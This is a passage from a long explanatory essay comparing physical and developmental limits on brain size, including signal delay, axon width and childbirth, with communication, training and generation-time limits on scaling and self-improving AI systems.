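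No large brain comes close to this. Hofman estimates that each module of the human cortex (a small cluster of closely connected neurons) sends fibres to about a thousand others. If each of those connects to a thousand more, a signal can reach up to a million modules in two steps. Relaying signals this way keeps the number of fibres manageable, but every extra step adds a delay at a synapse.

Even so, Hofman's measurements of monkeys, apes and humans show that white matter grows about 2.4-fold when brain volume doubles, while grey matter about doubles. White matter takes up 9 per cent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about a third in humans. *Relation of connectome topology to brain volume across 103 mammalian species* (Puxeddu, Faskowitz and colleagues, 2024) found a slightly smaller increase in white matter across mammals, equivalent to about 2.2-fold for each doubling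 of brain volume.

Both figures are well below the fourfold to sixfold growth needed to keep delays constant. They are even slightly below the 2.5-fold growth needed if the number of neurons doubled and each neuron kept the same number of long fibres at the same width. So larger brains must have fewer long connections for their size, or shorter or thinner ones.

Brain scans of primates support this. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* (Ardesch, Scholtens and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 species whose brains differed 350-fold in size. Larger brains had sparser long-range connections, and signals needed more steps to get from one region to another. But scans cannot show individual axons, and the study had only one animal for several species. An earlier analysis of the mammal scans that Puxeddu and colleagues used found that overall connectivity was about the same across species,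 so larger brains may not always have sparser connections.

### How thin can an axon be?

Thinner axons would leave room for more connections, but below a certain width they become unreliable. Heat makes the channels that let ions through an axon's membrane open and shut at random. A wide axon has so many channels that the errors average out, but in a very thin one, a single channel opening by accident can set off a pulse.

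Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that axons become "impossibly noisy" at about 150 to 200 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) in diameter. But in *Stochastic Simulations on the Reliability of Action Potential Propagation in Thin Axons*, Faisal and Laughlin (2007) calculated that accidental pulses become frequent enough to disrupt communication only below about 80 to 100 nanometres. At 200 nanometres, the pulses occurred about once a second in their simulations.

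The range that Laughlin gave the magazine is better understood as the widths at which noise already does some harm. In a simulated axon 200 nanometres wide, the timing of pulses became less precise as they travelled, and after 2 millimetres each pulse carried about a quarter less information than at the start. Axons wider than 500 nanometres were reliable.

Many real axons are close to the limit. Those that carry signals across the surface of the cerebellum average 200 nanometres in diameter, and the local branches of many cortical neurons average 300. Stiffer channel gates would open by chance less often but would take more energy to open, so axons could not be much thinner without signalling less accurately or using more energy. Faisal and Laughlin's results come from models, because axons this thin are very hard to record from. But the models gave similar results for squid and rodent axons,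 which have different channels and work at very different temperatures.

### How do large brains cope?

Brains reduce the need for long, fast connections mainly by grouping neurons into modules, dividing work between the two hemispheres, and, in primates, packing neurons closely together.

A module processes signals mostly over short distances and sends only the results further. Puxeddu and colleagues found that modules are more compact and more densely connected in larger brains. The separation of grey from white matter may have a similar purpose. In the model in *Segregation of the Brain into Gray and White Matter*, long fibres that run among the neurons of a local circuit push the neurons apart and slow the circuit down. Moving the long fibres into a separate layer keeps local delays short.

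Modules have a drawback, since some problems require several of them to work together. Scientific American reports that Emiliano Santarnecchi found higher IQs in people with shorter paths between brain regions, and that Edward Bullmore and colleagues found better working memory in people whose brain regions communicated more directly. These are correlations, and the second study tested only 29 people, but they suggest that having fewer long connections reduces some of a brain's ability.

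Specialised hemispheres may also be a response to delay. In *Time is of the essence* (1994), James Ringo and colleagues calculated that a signal takes more than 25 milliseconds to travel between the human temporal lobes, on either side of the head, along a fibre of average width. One crossing may be tolerable, but a task that needed four would take at least 100 milliseconds, which is slow for understanding speech or catching a ball. They proposed that brains avoid this delay by keeping each urgent, detailed task within one hemisphere. If so, larger brains should have more specialised hemispheres.

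*Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (Ocklenburg, El Basbasse and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction with paw and hand preferences in 28 species. Before collecting the data, the researchers registered six predictions. They expected species with heavier brains to have more left-handed animals, more right-handed ones and fewer with no preference, and they expected the same of species with more neurons. Only the two predictions about right-handers held up. Left-handers were less common in larger-brained species, and the share of animals with no preference did not depend on brain size.

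The last result is the most damaging to Ringo's argument, which is about whether an animal favours one side, not which side it favours. But hand preference is an indirect measure of how a brain divides its work. Ardesch and colleagues examined the wiring directly and found that matching regions on the left and right differed more in their connections in larger primate brains. Puxeddu and colleagues, however, found that modules spanning both hemispheres were about as common in large brains as in small ones. Delay is probably one reason hemispheres specialise, but there must be others.

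Primates have a further advantage because their neurons stay about as close together as their number rises. In most other mammals, neurons get larger as they become more numerous, so they also sit further apart. *Different scaling of white matter volume, cortical connectivity, and gyrification* found that when the number of neurons in a rodent's cortex doubles, the cortex becomes about three times as large and its white matter about four times. In primates, the cortex only about doubles in size. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* infers that early primates acquired changes that stopped their neurons from growing as they became more numerous.

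A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms, according to Scientific American. That brain would be about 32 times as heavy as ours, so signals would have to travel about three times as far. Primates therefore gained far more from a change in the design of their neurons than they could have gained from wider axons. Only the lineage that evolved this change could use it, as with the energy-saving neurons of birds.

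### Is there a largest useful brain?

Hofman's estimate that brains stop improving at about 3,500 cc comes mainly from a calculation about space rather than from these delays. He extended the trend in living primates to larger brains and subtracted the predicted volume of the neocortex, including its white matter, from the whole. This left the volume of the cerebellum, the brainstem and other deep structures. These structures would grow until the brain reached about 3,575 cc and then shrink, because the neocortex would take up a growing share of the space. At about 8,750 cc, the neocortex would fill the whole brain.

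A brain does not necessarily think best at the size where its deep structures are largest. Hofman argues, plausibly, that a larger brain would be worse at integrating its own activity, but he does not measure this. His calculation also assumes that a 3,500 cc brain would follow the same design as a monkey's, though he acknowledges that evolution might produce new structures or more specialised regions.

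Two other estimates are somewhat lower. Prothero and Sundsten modelled the folds of the cortex, which let a large surface fit into the skull. Fibres have to pass through the base of each fold, and in their model the total area of these openings begins to shrink once the brain exceeds 2,800 cc. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled processing power from the speed of axons and the number of connections. According to Hofman, they put the best brain size at about twice the present one and found that the human brain's processing power is 20 to 30 per cent below the maximum.

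If Cochrane's model is right, doubling the brain's size would increase its processing power by only 25 to 43 per cent, and a hominin short of food might well have done better without the extra tissue. But the model also implies that when brains stopped growing, at about 1,450 cc, further growth could still have improved them. Delays also rose gradually. Distances inside hominin brains increased by almost half as the brains grew from 450 to 1,450 cc, and this did not stop them from growing. Delay probably reduced the benefit of each further increase without setting the final size.

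All these limits apply to making a brain larger with its existing parts. They do not show that intelligence itself has diminishing returns, since faster fibres or smaller neurons would change the limits, and engineers have fibres much faster than the brain's.

### How much delay is there in a building-sized computer?

A signal in an optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres per second, more than a million times as fast as in the fastest axon. It crosses a 200-metre data centre in a millionth of a second. Judged by signal speed alone, delay should hardly matter to a computer.

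But a processor also works much faster than a neuron, so a fairer measure of communication delay is the number of steps a component could take while it waits. A neuron needs roughly 2 milliseconds to fire and recover, so Ringo's 25 milliseconds between the temporal lobes is about 12 steps. A chip that runs at 2 billion steps per second could take 2,000 steps in the microsecond a signal needs to cross the 200-metre building. Leading AI chips could perform a million billion calculations per second by the early 2020s, which is a billion calculations in that microsecond.

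A delay of 12 steps would limit the computer to about 1.2 metres across. A data centre is therefore much larger, relative to the speed of its parts, than a human brain. The comparison is rough, because a neuron does more in one step than a transistor does. It also leaves out the switches that direct messages between chips and the software that prepares those messages. With these included, the delay is typically several microseconds.

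Signal delays between chips don't matter if each chip works on a separate problem, but if each needs results from the others before it can continue, the chips may spend much of their time idle. Training a large AI model falls between these two cases.

### How do many chips train one model?

Current AI models are artificial neural networks, whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called parameters. To train a language model, computers give it a batch of text, compare its predictions with the words that follow, and calculate how to change each parameter to reduce the errors. They make these changes before starting the next batch. A batch may contain millions of tokens, which are words or parts of words.

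No single chip could do this quickly enough or hold a large model in its memory, so developers divide the work among many chips in several ways at once.

In data parallelism, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different parts of the batch. At the end of each step, they average their corrections so that the copies stay identical. In pipeline parallelism, different chips hold different layers of the network, and each passes its results to the next. In tensor parallelism, several chips share the arithmetic of a single layer and have to combine their results before the next layer can begin.

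Data parallelism requires one large exchange between chips per step, while tensor parallelism requires several in every layer. Developers therefore usually put the chips that share a layer next to each other, with very fast links, and use slower links between groups. Large brains are arranged similarly, with dense connections inside modules and sparse ones between them.

An exchange can be slow because the message has far to go or because it is large. If a model has a trillion parameters and the correction to each takes 2 bytes, every copy has to send 2 terabytes of corrections at each step. This would take 40 seconds over one link that carries 50 gigabytes per second, but 0.04 seconds if a thousand chips each held a thousandth of the model and had their own such link. Adding links can therefore shorten the time it takes to send a large message, but not the time the first bit takes to arrive,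 which limits even the smallest message.

### The "latency wall"

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph of Epoch AI, examines how far these delays would limit training. It assumes that developers would not want a training run to last more than about three months. Under the paper's main assumptions, chips would begin to spend a significant share of their time waiting for data once a run exceeded about 10^28 calculations, roughly a hundred times the largest run at the time. Beyond about 10^31 calculations, a limit Epoch AI called the latency wall, no number of chips could finish the run in three months.

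A simplified calculation shows why such a wall exists. Training steps must happen in order because each one starts from the parameters produced by the last. Within a step, the data must also pass through the layers in order, first forwards to make predictions and then backwards to work out corrections. Suppose the network has 100 layers, each layer needs four exchanges between chips per step, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds. Each step then takes at least 4 milliseconds, even if the arithmetic takes no time. A three-month training run lasts about 7.9 million seconds, so it can fit at most about 2 billion steps.

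A common rule of thumb is to train a model on 20 tokens for each parameter. Training takes about six calculations per parameter per token, so a run of 2 × 10^31 calculations would train a model with 400 trillion parameters on 8,000 trillion tokens. Processing those tokens in batches of 4 million would take 2 billion steps, which would fill the whole three months. A larger run would not finish in time, however many chips it used.

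The wall is far above the size of training runs in 2024. Even a run of 10^29 calculations, which Davidson and colleagues projected for GPT-6, would be only a hundredth of that size, though well into the range where Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected waiting to become a serious problem. The wall's position also depends heavily on batch size. If batches can be four times as large, the same number of steps covers four times as many tokens. Under the rule of thumb, the model can then have four times as many parameters too, so the largest possible run becomes sixteen times as large.

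### What has changed since 2024?

Batches have grown. Meta increased the batch size to 16 million tokens while training its largest Llama 3 model, released in July 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 63 million for DeepSeek-V3, released that December. In the simplified calculation, a batch of 63 million tokens would move the wall from 2 × 10^31 to about 5 × 10^33 calculations, if nothing else changed. But a model trained with that many calculations would probably have more than 100 layers, which would bring the wall closer again.

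Larger batches reduce the number of training steps only up to a point. Each batch gives an estimate of the best direction to change the parameters, and more text makes the estimate more accurate. Once the estimate is accurate enough, doubling the batch doubles the calculations in each step but barely reduces the number of steps. Researchers call this point the critical batch size. *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024) found that it rises with the amount of training data and depends little on the size of the model. Very large runs use more data, so they can use larger batches efficiently. But the critical batch size rises more slowly than the amount of data, so the number of steps still grows.

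Another approach is to communicate less often. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced one such method, DiLoCo, in 2023. Eight groups of chips each trained their own copy of a model for about 500 steps, then combined their changes and continued from the combined result. They exchanged data 500 times less often than in ordinary data parallelism and produced a model about as good. The models were small, with at most a few hundred million parameters. In late 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train a model with 10 billion parameters on computers on three continents.

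DiLoCo makes the distance between groups much less important, so a company could train one model in several data centres and draw power from several grids. It helps less with the latency wall, because within each group the data must still pass through every layer in order, and each step must wait for the previous one. DiLoCo eases this limit only if adding groups lets each group take fewer steps.

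Developers have also begun to spend more of their computing power on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Thousands of copies can make these attempts separately and send back only the results. But a language model produces each answer one token at a time. At 100 tokens per second, 100,000 tokens of reasoning take almost 17 minutes, and extra chips do little to shorten that. As models work on longer tasks, waiting for the slowest attempts may become a larger problem than the distance between chips.

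Communication delay makes very large training runs less efficient, but engineers have kept finding ways around it. The 2024 wall applied to one way of training, much as Hofman's 3,500 cc limit applies to one design of brain. AI developers have changed their training methods within a few years, whereas the human brain still uses the same kinds of axon and synapse as other mammals' brains.

### Can many copies avoid the problem?

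A developer who cannot make one system larger can run more copies of it. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so each copy can often stay within a single rack, where delays are short. The copies can exchange written messages, and distance hardly slows this kind of work, because a signal takes about a tenth of a second to travel halfway around the world through a fibre, much less time than a copy needs to write a page.

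When many copies of a model work together, someone has to divide the work and combine the results. If 1,000 copies all consulted one another, there would be 499,500 pairs, and each copy would spend most of its time reading messages. A hierarchy reduces the number of messages, as modules do in a brain, but information may then fail to reach the copy that needs it. Copies of the same model are also likely to produce the same ideas and make the same mistakes, so they will duplicate some of their work.

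Some tasks have to be done in order, however many workers there are. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made this point about processors in 1967. If a tenth of a project has to be done in sequence and the rest can be divided perfectly, 100 copies of an AI complete it about 9 times as fast as one, and no number of copies can complete it more than 10 times as fast. In AI research, experiments have to run in sequence when the design of each depends on the result of the previous one.

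Reading a colleague's notes is also different from acquiring their skill. If one copy becomes better at a task through further training, the others can adopt its new parameters. But if a thousand copies each learn something different, combining what they have learned in a single model requires more training, which again requires moving large amounts of data between chips. DiLoCo can average separate copies because they all return to the same parameters every few hundred steps. Copies that had trained apart for months might have changed too much for a simple average to work.

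Ord's model accounts for some of this through λ, which measures how much extra researchers contribute. If λ is 0.7, 1,000 times as many AI researchers make about 126 times as much progress in a given period, but if λ is 0.3, they make only about 8 times as much. Slow coordination and experiments that must run one after another reduce λ. If these delays pushed λ below β, the rate at which ideas become harder to find, they could prevent an intelligence explosion even if every copy worked at full speed.

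## What does a larger brain cost in birth, childhood and reproduction?

Energy needs and signal delays are burdens of running a large brain. Growing one is a separate burden, which falls mostly on the mother and other carers, years before the brain is much use to its owner. Selection could therefore have stopped enlarging brains even if the benefits of a larger adult brain would have easily outweighed its energy needs.

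### The obstetrical dilemma

Hominins walked upright at least 4 million years ago, about 2 million years before their brains began to grow much. Large-headed babies then had to pass through a pelvis that selection had shaped for walking. The anthropologist Sherwood Washburn called this the "obstetrical dilemma" in 1960. A wider pelvis would make birth easier, but supporters thought it would make walking less efficient, because the muscles at the side of the hip would have to work harder to keep the body level on one leg. Washburn proposed that selection had shortened pregnancy instead, so that babies were born while their heads still fitted.

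A human newborn's brain is less than 30 per cent of its adult size, compared with about 40 per cent for a chimpanzee's. The zoologist Adolf Portmann estimated that pregnancy would have to last 18 to 21 months for a human baby to be as mature at birth as a chimpanzee.

*Metabolic hypothesis for human altriciality* (Dunsworth, Warrener and colleagues, 2012) challenged this account. Altriciality means helplessness at birth. A human newborn's brain is small relative to an adult's mainly because adult human brains are so large. Human pregnancies last 37 days longer than expected for a primate of the mother's weight, and human newborns' brains are 47 per cent larger than those of newborn gorillas. It also looked doubtful that a wider pelvis makes walking harder, because in a study of 15 men and women, pelvic width did not predict how hard the hip muscles had to work. A baby born with 40 per cent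 of its adult brain size would need a birth canal only about 3 centimetres wider, and some living women already have one that wide.

Dunsworth and colleagues argued that the mother's metabolism sets the length of pregnancy. By the sixth month, a pregnant woman uses energy at about twice her pre-pregnancy resting rate. People can rarely sustain more than 2 to 2.5 times their resting rate, so her energy use barely rises after that. But the fetus keeps growing, and by nine months it is about to need more energy than she can supply. On this account, the resulting metabolic stress triggers labour.

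Cordey, Webb and Haeusler (2023) object in *Take it to the limit* that the proposed metabolic ceiling of 2.1 times the resting rate comes from one small study. The metabolic account also doesn't explain the tight fit between baby and pelvis. If a wider pelvis had no drawbacks, selection should have widened it, because obstructed labour can kill both mother and baby. Obstructed labour causes about one in seven maternal deaths in Ethiopia, according to *Reconsidering the developmental origins of adult disease paradigm*. One possibility Dunsworth and colleagues suggest is that richer diets have recently made babies larger and pelves have not had time to adapt.

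A wide pelvis may also support the internal organs less well. In an upright body, the muscles and tissues across the bottom of the pelvis have to hold these organs up, and women with wider pelvic openings more often have disorders such as prolapse, in which organs slip down. *There is an obstetrical dilemma* (2023) accepts that human pregnancy is not shortened but argues that a dilemma remains, since the baby still has to fit through the pelvis. According to Grunstra's *Humans are not unique* (2026), most researchers now see the tight fit as a compromise between many opposing pressures. Washburn was probably wrong about shortened pregnancy, but he may well have been right that selection could not widen the pelvis freely. The mother's energy supply and the width of her pelvis could both limit a baby's size.

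Difficult births also have causes other than large brains. In *Comparative primate analysis shows that humans are not unique*, Torres-Tamayo, Schlager and colleagues (2026) compared newborn heads with the narrowest part of the pelvic inlet in each species. Humans had the tightest fit of any ape, but squirrel monkeys and bushbabies had tighter ones. Small primates generally have a tighter fit than large ones. Grunstra found difficult births across the placental mammals, including wild ones, and some species had them at least as often as humans. A tight fit isn't always deadly. Japanese macaques also have one, but a group of 112 females had no deaths in childbirth in 27 years.

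### Why a few births always go wrong

Mitteroecker, Huttegger and colleagues (2016), in *Cliff-edge model of obstetric selection in humans*, tried to explain why obstructed labour is still so common, at 3 to 6 per cent of births worldwide. Their model has one variable, D, the size of the baby minus the size of the birth canal. Larger newborns survive better, and a narrow pelvis may have benefits too, so fitness rises steadily with D until D reaches zero. Above zero, the baby no longer fits, and without surgery fitness falls to zero.

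The safest-looking answer would be for every baby to fall just short of the edge. But D varies from birth to birth, roughly in a bell curve, and selection can only move the whole curve. Suppose fitness is 1 at the edge and falls by 0.1 for each standard deviation below it (a standard deviation is a measure of spread, and about two thirds of births lie within one of the average). The model then gives these results:

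| Average D, in standard deviations below the edge | Births obstructed | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.46 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.73 |
| 1.7 | 4.5% | 0.78 |
| 2.5 | 0.6% | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.70 |

Average fitness is highest when the average D is 1.7 standard deviations below the edge, even though 4.5 per cent of births are then obstructed. If D rose by a hundredth of a standard deviation in 100,000 births at that point, about 95,500 babies would still fit, and each would gain 0.001 units of fitness, or 95.5 units in total. About 94 more would go over the edge and lose almost one unit each. The gain and the loss nearly cancel, so selection does not move the average either way.

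A narrower bell curve would reduce the number of obstructed births, but selection cannot easily produce one. Half of the genes that affect the baby's size come from the father and are unrelated to the mother's pelvis, and nutrition adds further variation. Mothers with large heads tend to have pelves better shaped for large-headed babies, which helps somewhat. A second version of the model adds selection in men, who carry genes for head and pelvis size but never give birth. Selection in men therefore pushes D upwards without any cliff, and with the same slope of 0.1, the share of obstructed births rises to 11.1 per cent.

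The model shows that weak selection is enough to produce the observed rates, but it does not show that this selection exists. Mitteroecker and colleagues calculated slopes of 0.05 to 0.13 from rates of 2 to 6 per cent, so the match with real births is not an independent test. The idea applies to any trait that is useful up to a point and disastrous beyond it, and researchers have since used it to explain schizophrenia.

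In the model, growth can halt even though each increase in D is as useful as the last, right up to the edge. This matches world B of the earlier example, where growth stopped because the drawbacks increased. The average also settles well below the edge, so a hard limit can stop a population's growth before the average reaches it. This complicates the earlier argument that people with unusually large brains rule out a physical ceiling at the average. However, the limit in the model applies to newborn heads. A human brain is only about 350 to 400 cc at birth and more than triples in size afterwards, so selection could have enlarged adult brains further by extending growth after birth.

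### Have caesareans changed human evolution?

A caesarean section removes the cliff, because a baby too large for the birth canal can survive. Mitteroecker and colleagues therefore predicted that D would rise. If 3 per cent of births were obstructed before surgery became safe, and half of the variation in D is genetic, the rate of obstructed births should reach 3.6 per cent after two generations, or about 3.3 per cent in the version of the model that includes men.

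Grossman, an obstetrician, replied in *Are human heads getting larger?* (2017) that there was no evidence of larger newborn heads. Doctors perform more caesareans partly because they fear lawsuits and no longer learn to use forceps, and maternal obesity can also obstruct labour. Grossman also doubted the sharp edge, since some women deliver safely if they have longer to push. Measurements of heads and pelves predict only roughly which women will have caesareans. In *Obstetrical Constraints and the Origin of Extended Postnatal Brain Maturation*, such measurements correctly identified 79 per cent of the women who had caesareans and 71 per cent of those who did not.

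Some of these criticisms don't apply to the prediction, which was about babies that do not fit through the birth canal, not the number of caesareans. More than one in five births worldwide is now by caesarean, far more than obstructed labour can explain. If the edge were blurred, the model's numbers would change, but the basic trade-off would remain.

Watson and colleagues (2026) tested the model more directly by comparing Swiss babies born between 1896 and 1939 with French babies born between 2011 and 2013. The share of births at risk of a mismatch rose from 0.05 per cent to 14.6 per cent. This nearly 300-fold rise is far too large to be mainly genetic, although Watson and colleagues consider it support for the model, which predicts a rise of only a tenth to a fifth in two generations. Better-fed mothers, heavier babies and differences between the two populations are more likely explanations.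 The result shows that the fit between head and pelvis can change quickly, but not that caesareans changed it through evolution.

### The hungriest years

After birth, a child's growing brain competes with the rest of the body for energy. *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (Kuzawa and colleagues, 2014) combined scans of glucose use and volume in the brain from birth to adulthood. The brain's glucose use peaked in childhood, when it was equivalent to 66 per cent of the body's resting metabolism and 43 per cent of its total daily energy needs. For a child who needs 1,300 kcal a day, that would be about 560 kcal, slightly more than the earlier estimate for an adult's brain.

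Kuzawa's team found that the brain's glucose use peaks at about age five, according to PsyPost, a psychology news site. By then the brain is close to its adult volume, while the body is still small. Young children also form far more synapses than they will keep, and building and removing these takes extra energy. Researchers had assumed that the energy burden was heaviest at birth, when the brain is largest relative to the body. Older figures quoted by Judaš and colleagues put the brain's share of resting metabolism at 87 per cent in newborns and 44 per cent at age five.

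Between infancy and puberty, children's bodies grew most slowly when their brains used the most glucose. Kuzawa and colleagues conclude that human children grow slowly to save energy for their brains. The timing fits well but does not prove that one caused the other. Judaš and colleagues describe another explanation, from the anthropologist Barry Bogin, that childhood evolved mainly because it let mothers have more children. A human mother can stop breastfeeding when her child is around three and have another baby, while other people help to feed the older child. On this view, the extra time for brain growth was a useful side effect.

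Whatever first slowed growth, late maturity has evolutionary disadvantages. Suppose 2 per cent of young people die each year. If a larger brain delays the first child by five years, about 10 per cent fewer people will live long enough to have one. The larger brain has to make up for this through better survival or more surviving children. Longer generations also mean fewer rounds of selection in the same number of years.

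### Who pays for a growing brain?

A young animal needs a working brain to find enough food, but it needs food to build the brain. *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes* (van Schaik, Song and colleagues, 2023) calls this the bootstrapping problem. It gets worse as brains get larger, because a larger brain needs more energy and often more practice before it is useful. The paper's solution is parental provisioning, which means all the energy parents put into their young, including eggs, pregnancy, milk, food and warmth.

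If they are right, brains should grow fastest while parents are supplying the energy, and species whose parents supply more should have larger brains. Brain growth does slow sharply in many vertebrates when the young have to feed themselves. In a comparison of 1,176 bird species, those that fed their young for longer had larger brains. Birds that feed themselves from the start, such as ducks and chickens, hatch with more developed brains but end up with smaller brains for their size than birds that hatch helpless and rely on their parents for food.

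Among mammals, too, brains are larger relative to body size in species where others help the mother. Help from fathers has a stronger effect than help from others, perhaps because it is more reliable. Among sharks and rays, species that nourish their embryos beyond the yolk also have larger brains, although the pattern disappears above a body weight of about 100 kilograms. Most other fish simply release small eggs. These differences in what parents provide may help explain why birds and mammals have brains roughly ten times as large as those of cold-blooded vertebrates of similar size.

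Dunbar and Shultz (2017), in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?*, caution that explaining how a species could support a large brain does not explain why it evolved one. They also cite cases that don't fit the idea that help with childcare allows larger brains. Male marmosets and tamarins do a lot of childcare, yet these monkeys have smaller brains than expected, while gibbon fathers do little and gibbons have fairly large brains for their group size. Dunbar and Shultz think the demands of living in bonded groups drove the evolution of larger primate brains, and that energy and development only limited it.

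The two views are compatible, but they disagree about how much each factor explains. In the bird study, once the researchers accounted for parental provisioning, group size and most other measures of mental demand no longer predicted brain size. That may be because provisioning is easier to measure than social complexity. Cause could also run both ways, since cleverer parents can find more food for their young. Undark's *Of Evolution, Culture, and the Obstetrical Dilemma* describes a stronger version of this feedback, proposed by Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd, in which the helplessness of babies contributed to the evolution of larger brains. In their account, helpless babies need intelligent parents, who have larger-brained babies, who have to be born even more helpless.

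### Can one part of the brain grow alone?

A larger brain might also be wasteful to build if selection could not enlarge only the useful part. In 1995 Barbara Finlay and Richard Darlington compared the brains of 131 mammal species and found that the size of most parts, with the main exception of the system for smell, was highly predictable from the size of the whole. They proposed that the parts tend to grow together because they stop producing new neurons in much the same order across mammals.

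Suppose the cells that produce neurons double in number every day, stopping after 5 days in one region and after 10 in another. A mutation that stretches the whole schedule by a fifth allows one more doubling in the early region and two more in the late one, making the first twice as large and the second four times as large. A single change can therefore enlarge the whole brain while increasing the share taken up by late-developing parts, such as the cerebral cortex.

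This kind of developmental coupling would increase the energy needed for each improvement. The cortex uses nearly 60 per cent of the brain's energy, so adding 10 per cent more neurons to the cortex alone would raise the brain's energy use by about 6 per cent. If every part had to grow by 10 per cent, energy use would rise by 10 per cent. Selection would then stop favouring further growth sooner than if it could change each part separately.

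However, parts of the brain can change separately. In 2000 Robert Barton and Paul Harvey reported that connected brain regions in mammals had tended to grow or shrink together, independently of the rest of the brain. Mormyrid fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields, have an enormous cerebellum. Human brains became rounder after reaching their present size, so their proportions changed without overall growth.

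Judaš and colleagues report that neuron numbers in the cortex and cerebellum rise together across mammals. A shared schedule could cause this, but so could selection on two regions that work together. Coupling probably made some changes harder without fixing the brain's proportions, and nobody has shown that it stopped brains from growing.

### Accidents of anatomy and the price of learning

The narrow birth canal is largely an accident of ancestry. Harris and Malyango (2005), in *Evolutionary explanations in medical and health profession courses*, repeat the biologist George C. Williams's question of why babies do not come out through the abdomen. The reproductive tract has passed through the pelvis since early vertebrates evolved that layout hundreds of millions of years ago, and natural selection has never moved it through a series of small, useful steps. The limit on a pregnant woman's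 metabolism depends on one body feeding another from the inside, and slow growth in childhood depends on the brain and body sharing the same food.

Anything that has to learn before it becomes useful needs someone else to supply its resources in the meantime, and harder skills usually take longer to learn. In *A model for brain life history evolution*, natural selection favors large brains when getting food takes a high level of skill and maintaining skills takes a lot of energy. For AI, the nearest equivalent of this learning period is training, but a company that can copy the trained system pays for training only once.

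Processes other than childbirth can also have cliff edges, where a small overshoot is disastrous. If their results vary, the best average still leaves some failures. Engineers can often test a system and discard it before it does harm, which is a far smaller loss than the death of a mother and child. This works only if the test detects the fault. Engineers can also redesign one part without waiting for a mutation that changes the whole schedule of growth. Parts that depend on one another may still have to improve together, as the cortex and cerebellum seem to have done.

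## How fast can one AI generation build the next?

Ord calls the time a feedback loop takes to go round once its generation time. For people, it is the time between the birth of a parent and the birth of a child. For self-improving AI, it is the time from when one system starts helping with research to when the successor it helped build starts doing the same. That includes the time spent training the successor, which a company has to wait for even though it can copy a trained system as often as it likes.

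If each system builds a successor twice as capable, capability rises roughly a thousandfold in ten generations. That would take 250 years at the pace of human generations, but two and a half years at one generation every three months.

### From decades to months

Hominin brains grew from 450 to 1,450 cc over roughly 120,000 generations of about 25 years each. On average, each generation added less than a hundredth of a cubic centimetre.

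Researchers begin an AI generation by choosing a design and testing it in small experiments. They then pretrain the model by training it to predict an enormous amount of text. Further training, much of it reinforcement learning, makes the model better at following instructions and solving problems. Before release, the company tests it for faults and dangerous abilities.

Companies rarely publish how long all this takes, but DeepSeek has given some figures. It pretrained DeepSeek-V3 in about 54 days on 2,048 chips and released the model in December 2024. Less than four weeks later it released R1, which added reinforcement learning to the same pretrained model. An early version, R1-Zero, took about eight days of reinforcement learning on 512 chips.

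The leading American companies released new models every few months in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August, GPT-5.1 in November and GPT-5.2 in December.

Release dates are only a rough guide to generation time. Several releases may share one pretrained model, and a company usually has more than one model in development, so a new release every three months doesn't mean each took three months to build. On the other hand, a company can use a model for its own research before releasing it. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning.

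If a new AI generation arrived every three months, AI would go through 100 generations in the time of one human generation. But 120,000 generations would still take 30,000 years, so short generations alone can't explain why AI has improved so much faster than brains did. Each AI generation also changes far more than a human generation does, because developers can make many deliberate improvements at once.

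### Why not train for longer?

People need long childhoods partly because difficult skills take a long time to learn. A model might also learn more if its training lasted for years, but rapid progress makes long training runs wasteful.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date, and a training run has to keep the chips and methods it started with. Starting earlier leaves more time for training but means using worse chips and methods. The best length for a run is about 11 months if chips and methods together become three times as productive each year, and about 5 months if they become ten times as productive. Faster progress therefore favours a shorter training period, the model's equivalent of childhood, even if the skills are harder to learn.

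But more efficient training does not necessarily shorten a generation. If new software halves the computation a model needs, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time. Chips have become much faster, but pretraining still takes weeks or months because companies have mostly used the gains to train larger models on more data.

### Fast loops and slow loops

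AI systems can help improve AI in several ways, and each has its own generation time, which is how long one round of improvement takes. The quickest is to improve the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and instructions and organises its work. Ord puts the generation time at seconds for scaffolds, months for pretraining and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest patterns on today's chips.

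The loops that supply more computing power fall between pretraining and lithography in duration. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) estimates how long each step takes from the decision to go ahead.

| Way of getting more computing power | Estimated lead time |
|---|---|
| Renting chips | Almost none |
| Buying tens of thousands of chips | About 6 months |
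| Building a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| Building an advanced chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year to the lead time. If the trend at the time had continued, OpenAI would have had a trillion-dollar stock of chips by about 2030, but Epoch AI expected longer lead times to delay this until about 2035. Some projects go much faster than the table suggests, such as the first Colossus data centre, which Elon Musk's xAI finished in 122 days. Epoch AI still doubted that developers could shorten lead times enough to avoid a slowdown.

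A fast loop can keep running while a slow one waits, but the fast loop may run out of improvements. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffold while the model inside stays the same. He thinks the agent might make some progress but is very unlikely to improve without limit, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI system good at research.

Human history is a partial counterexample, because accumulated knowledge and larger populations sped up growth without larger brains. With better tools, a fixed model might likewise go further than Ord expects, especially if a company keeps adding copies of it.

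### When would growth become infinite?

In the simple growth equation, capability reaches infinity in finite time whenever r, the strength of the feedback, is above 1. Ord shows that this result depends on assuming continuous feedback, where every slight improvement immediately speeds up the research. But a better pretraining method doesn't improve the AI doing the research until a company has trained a new model with it.

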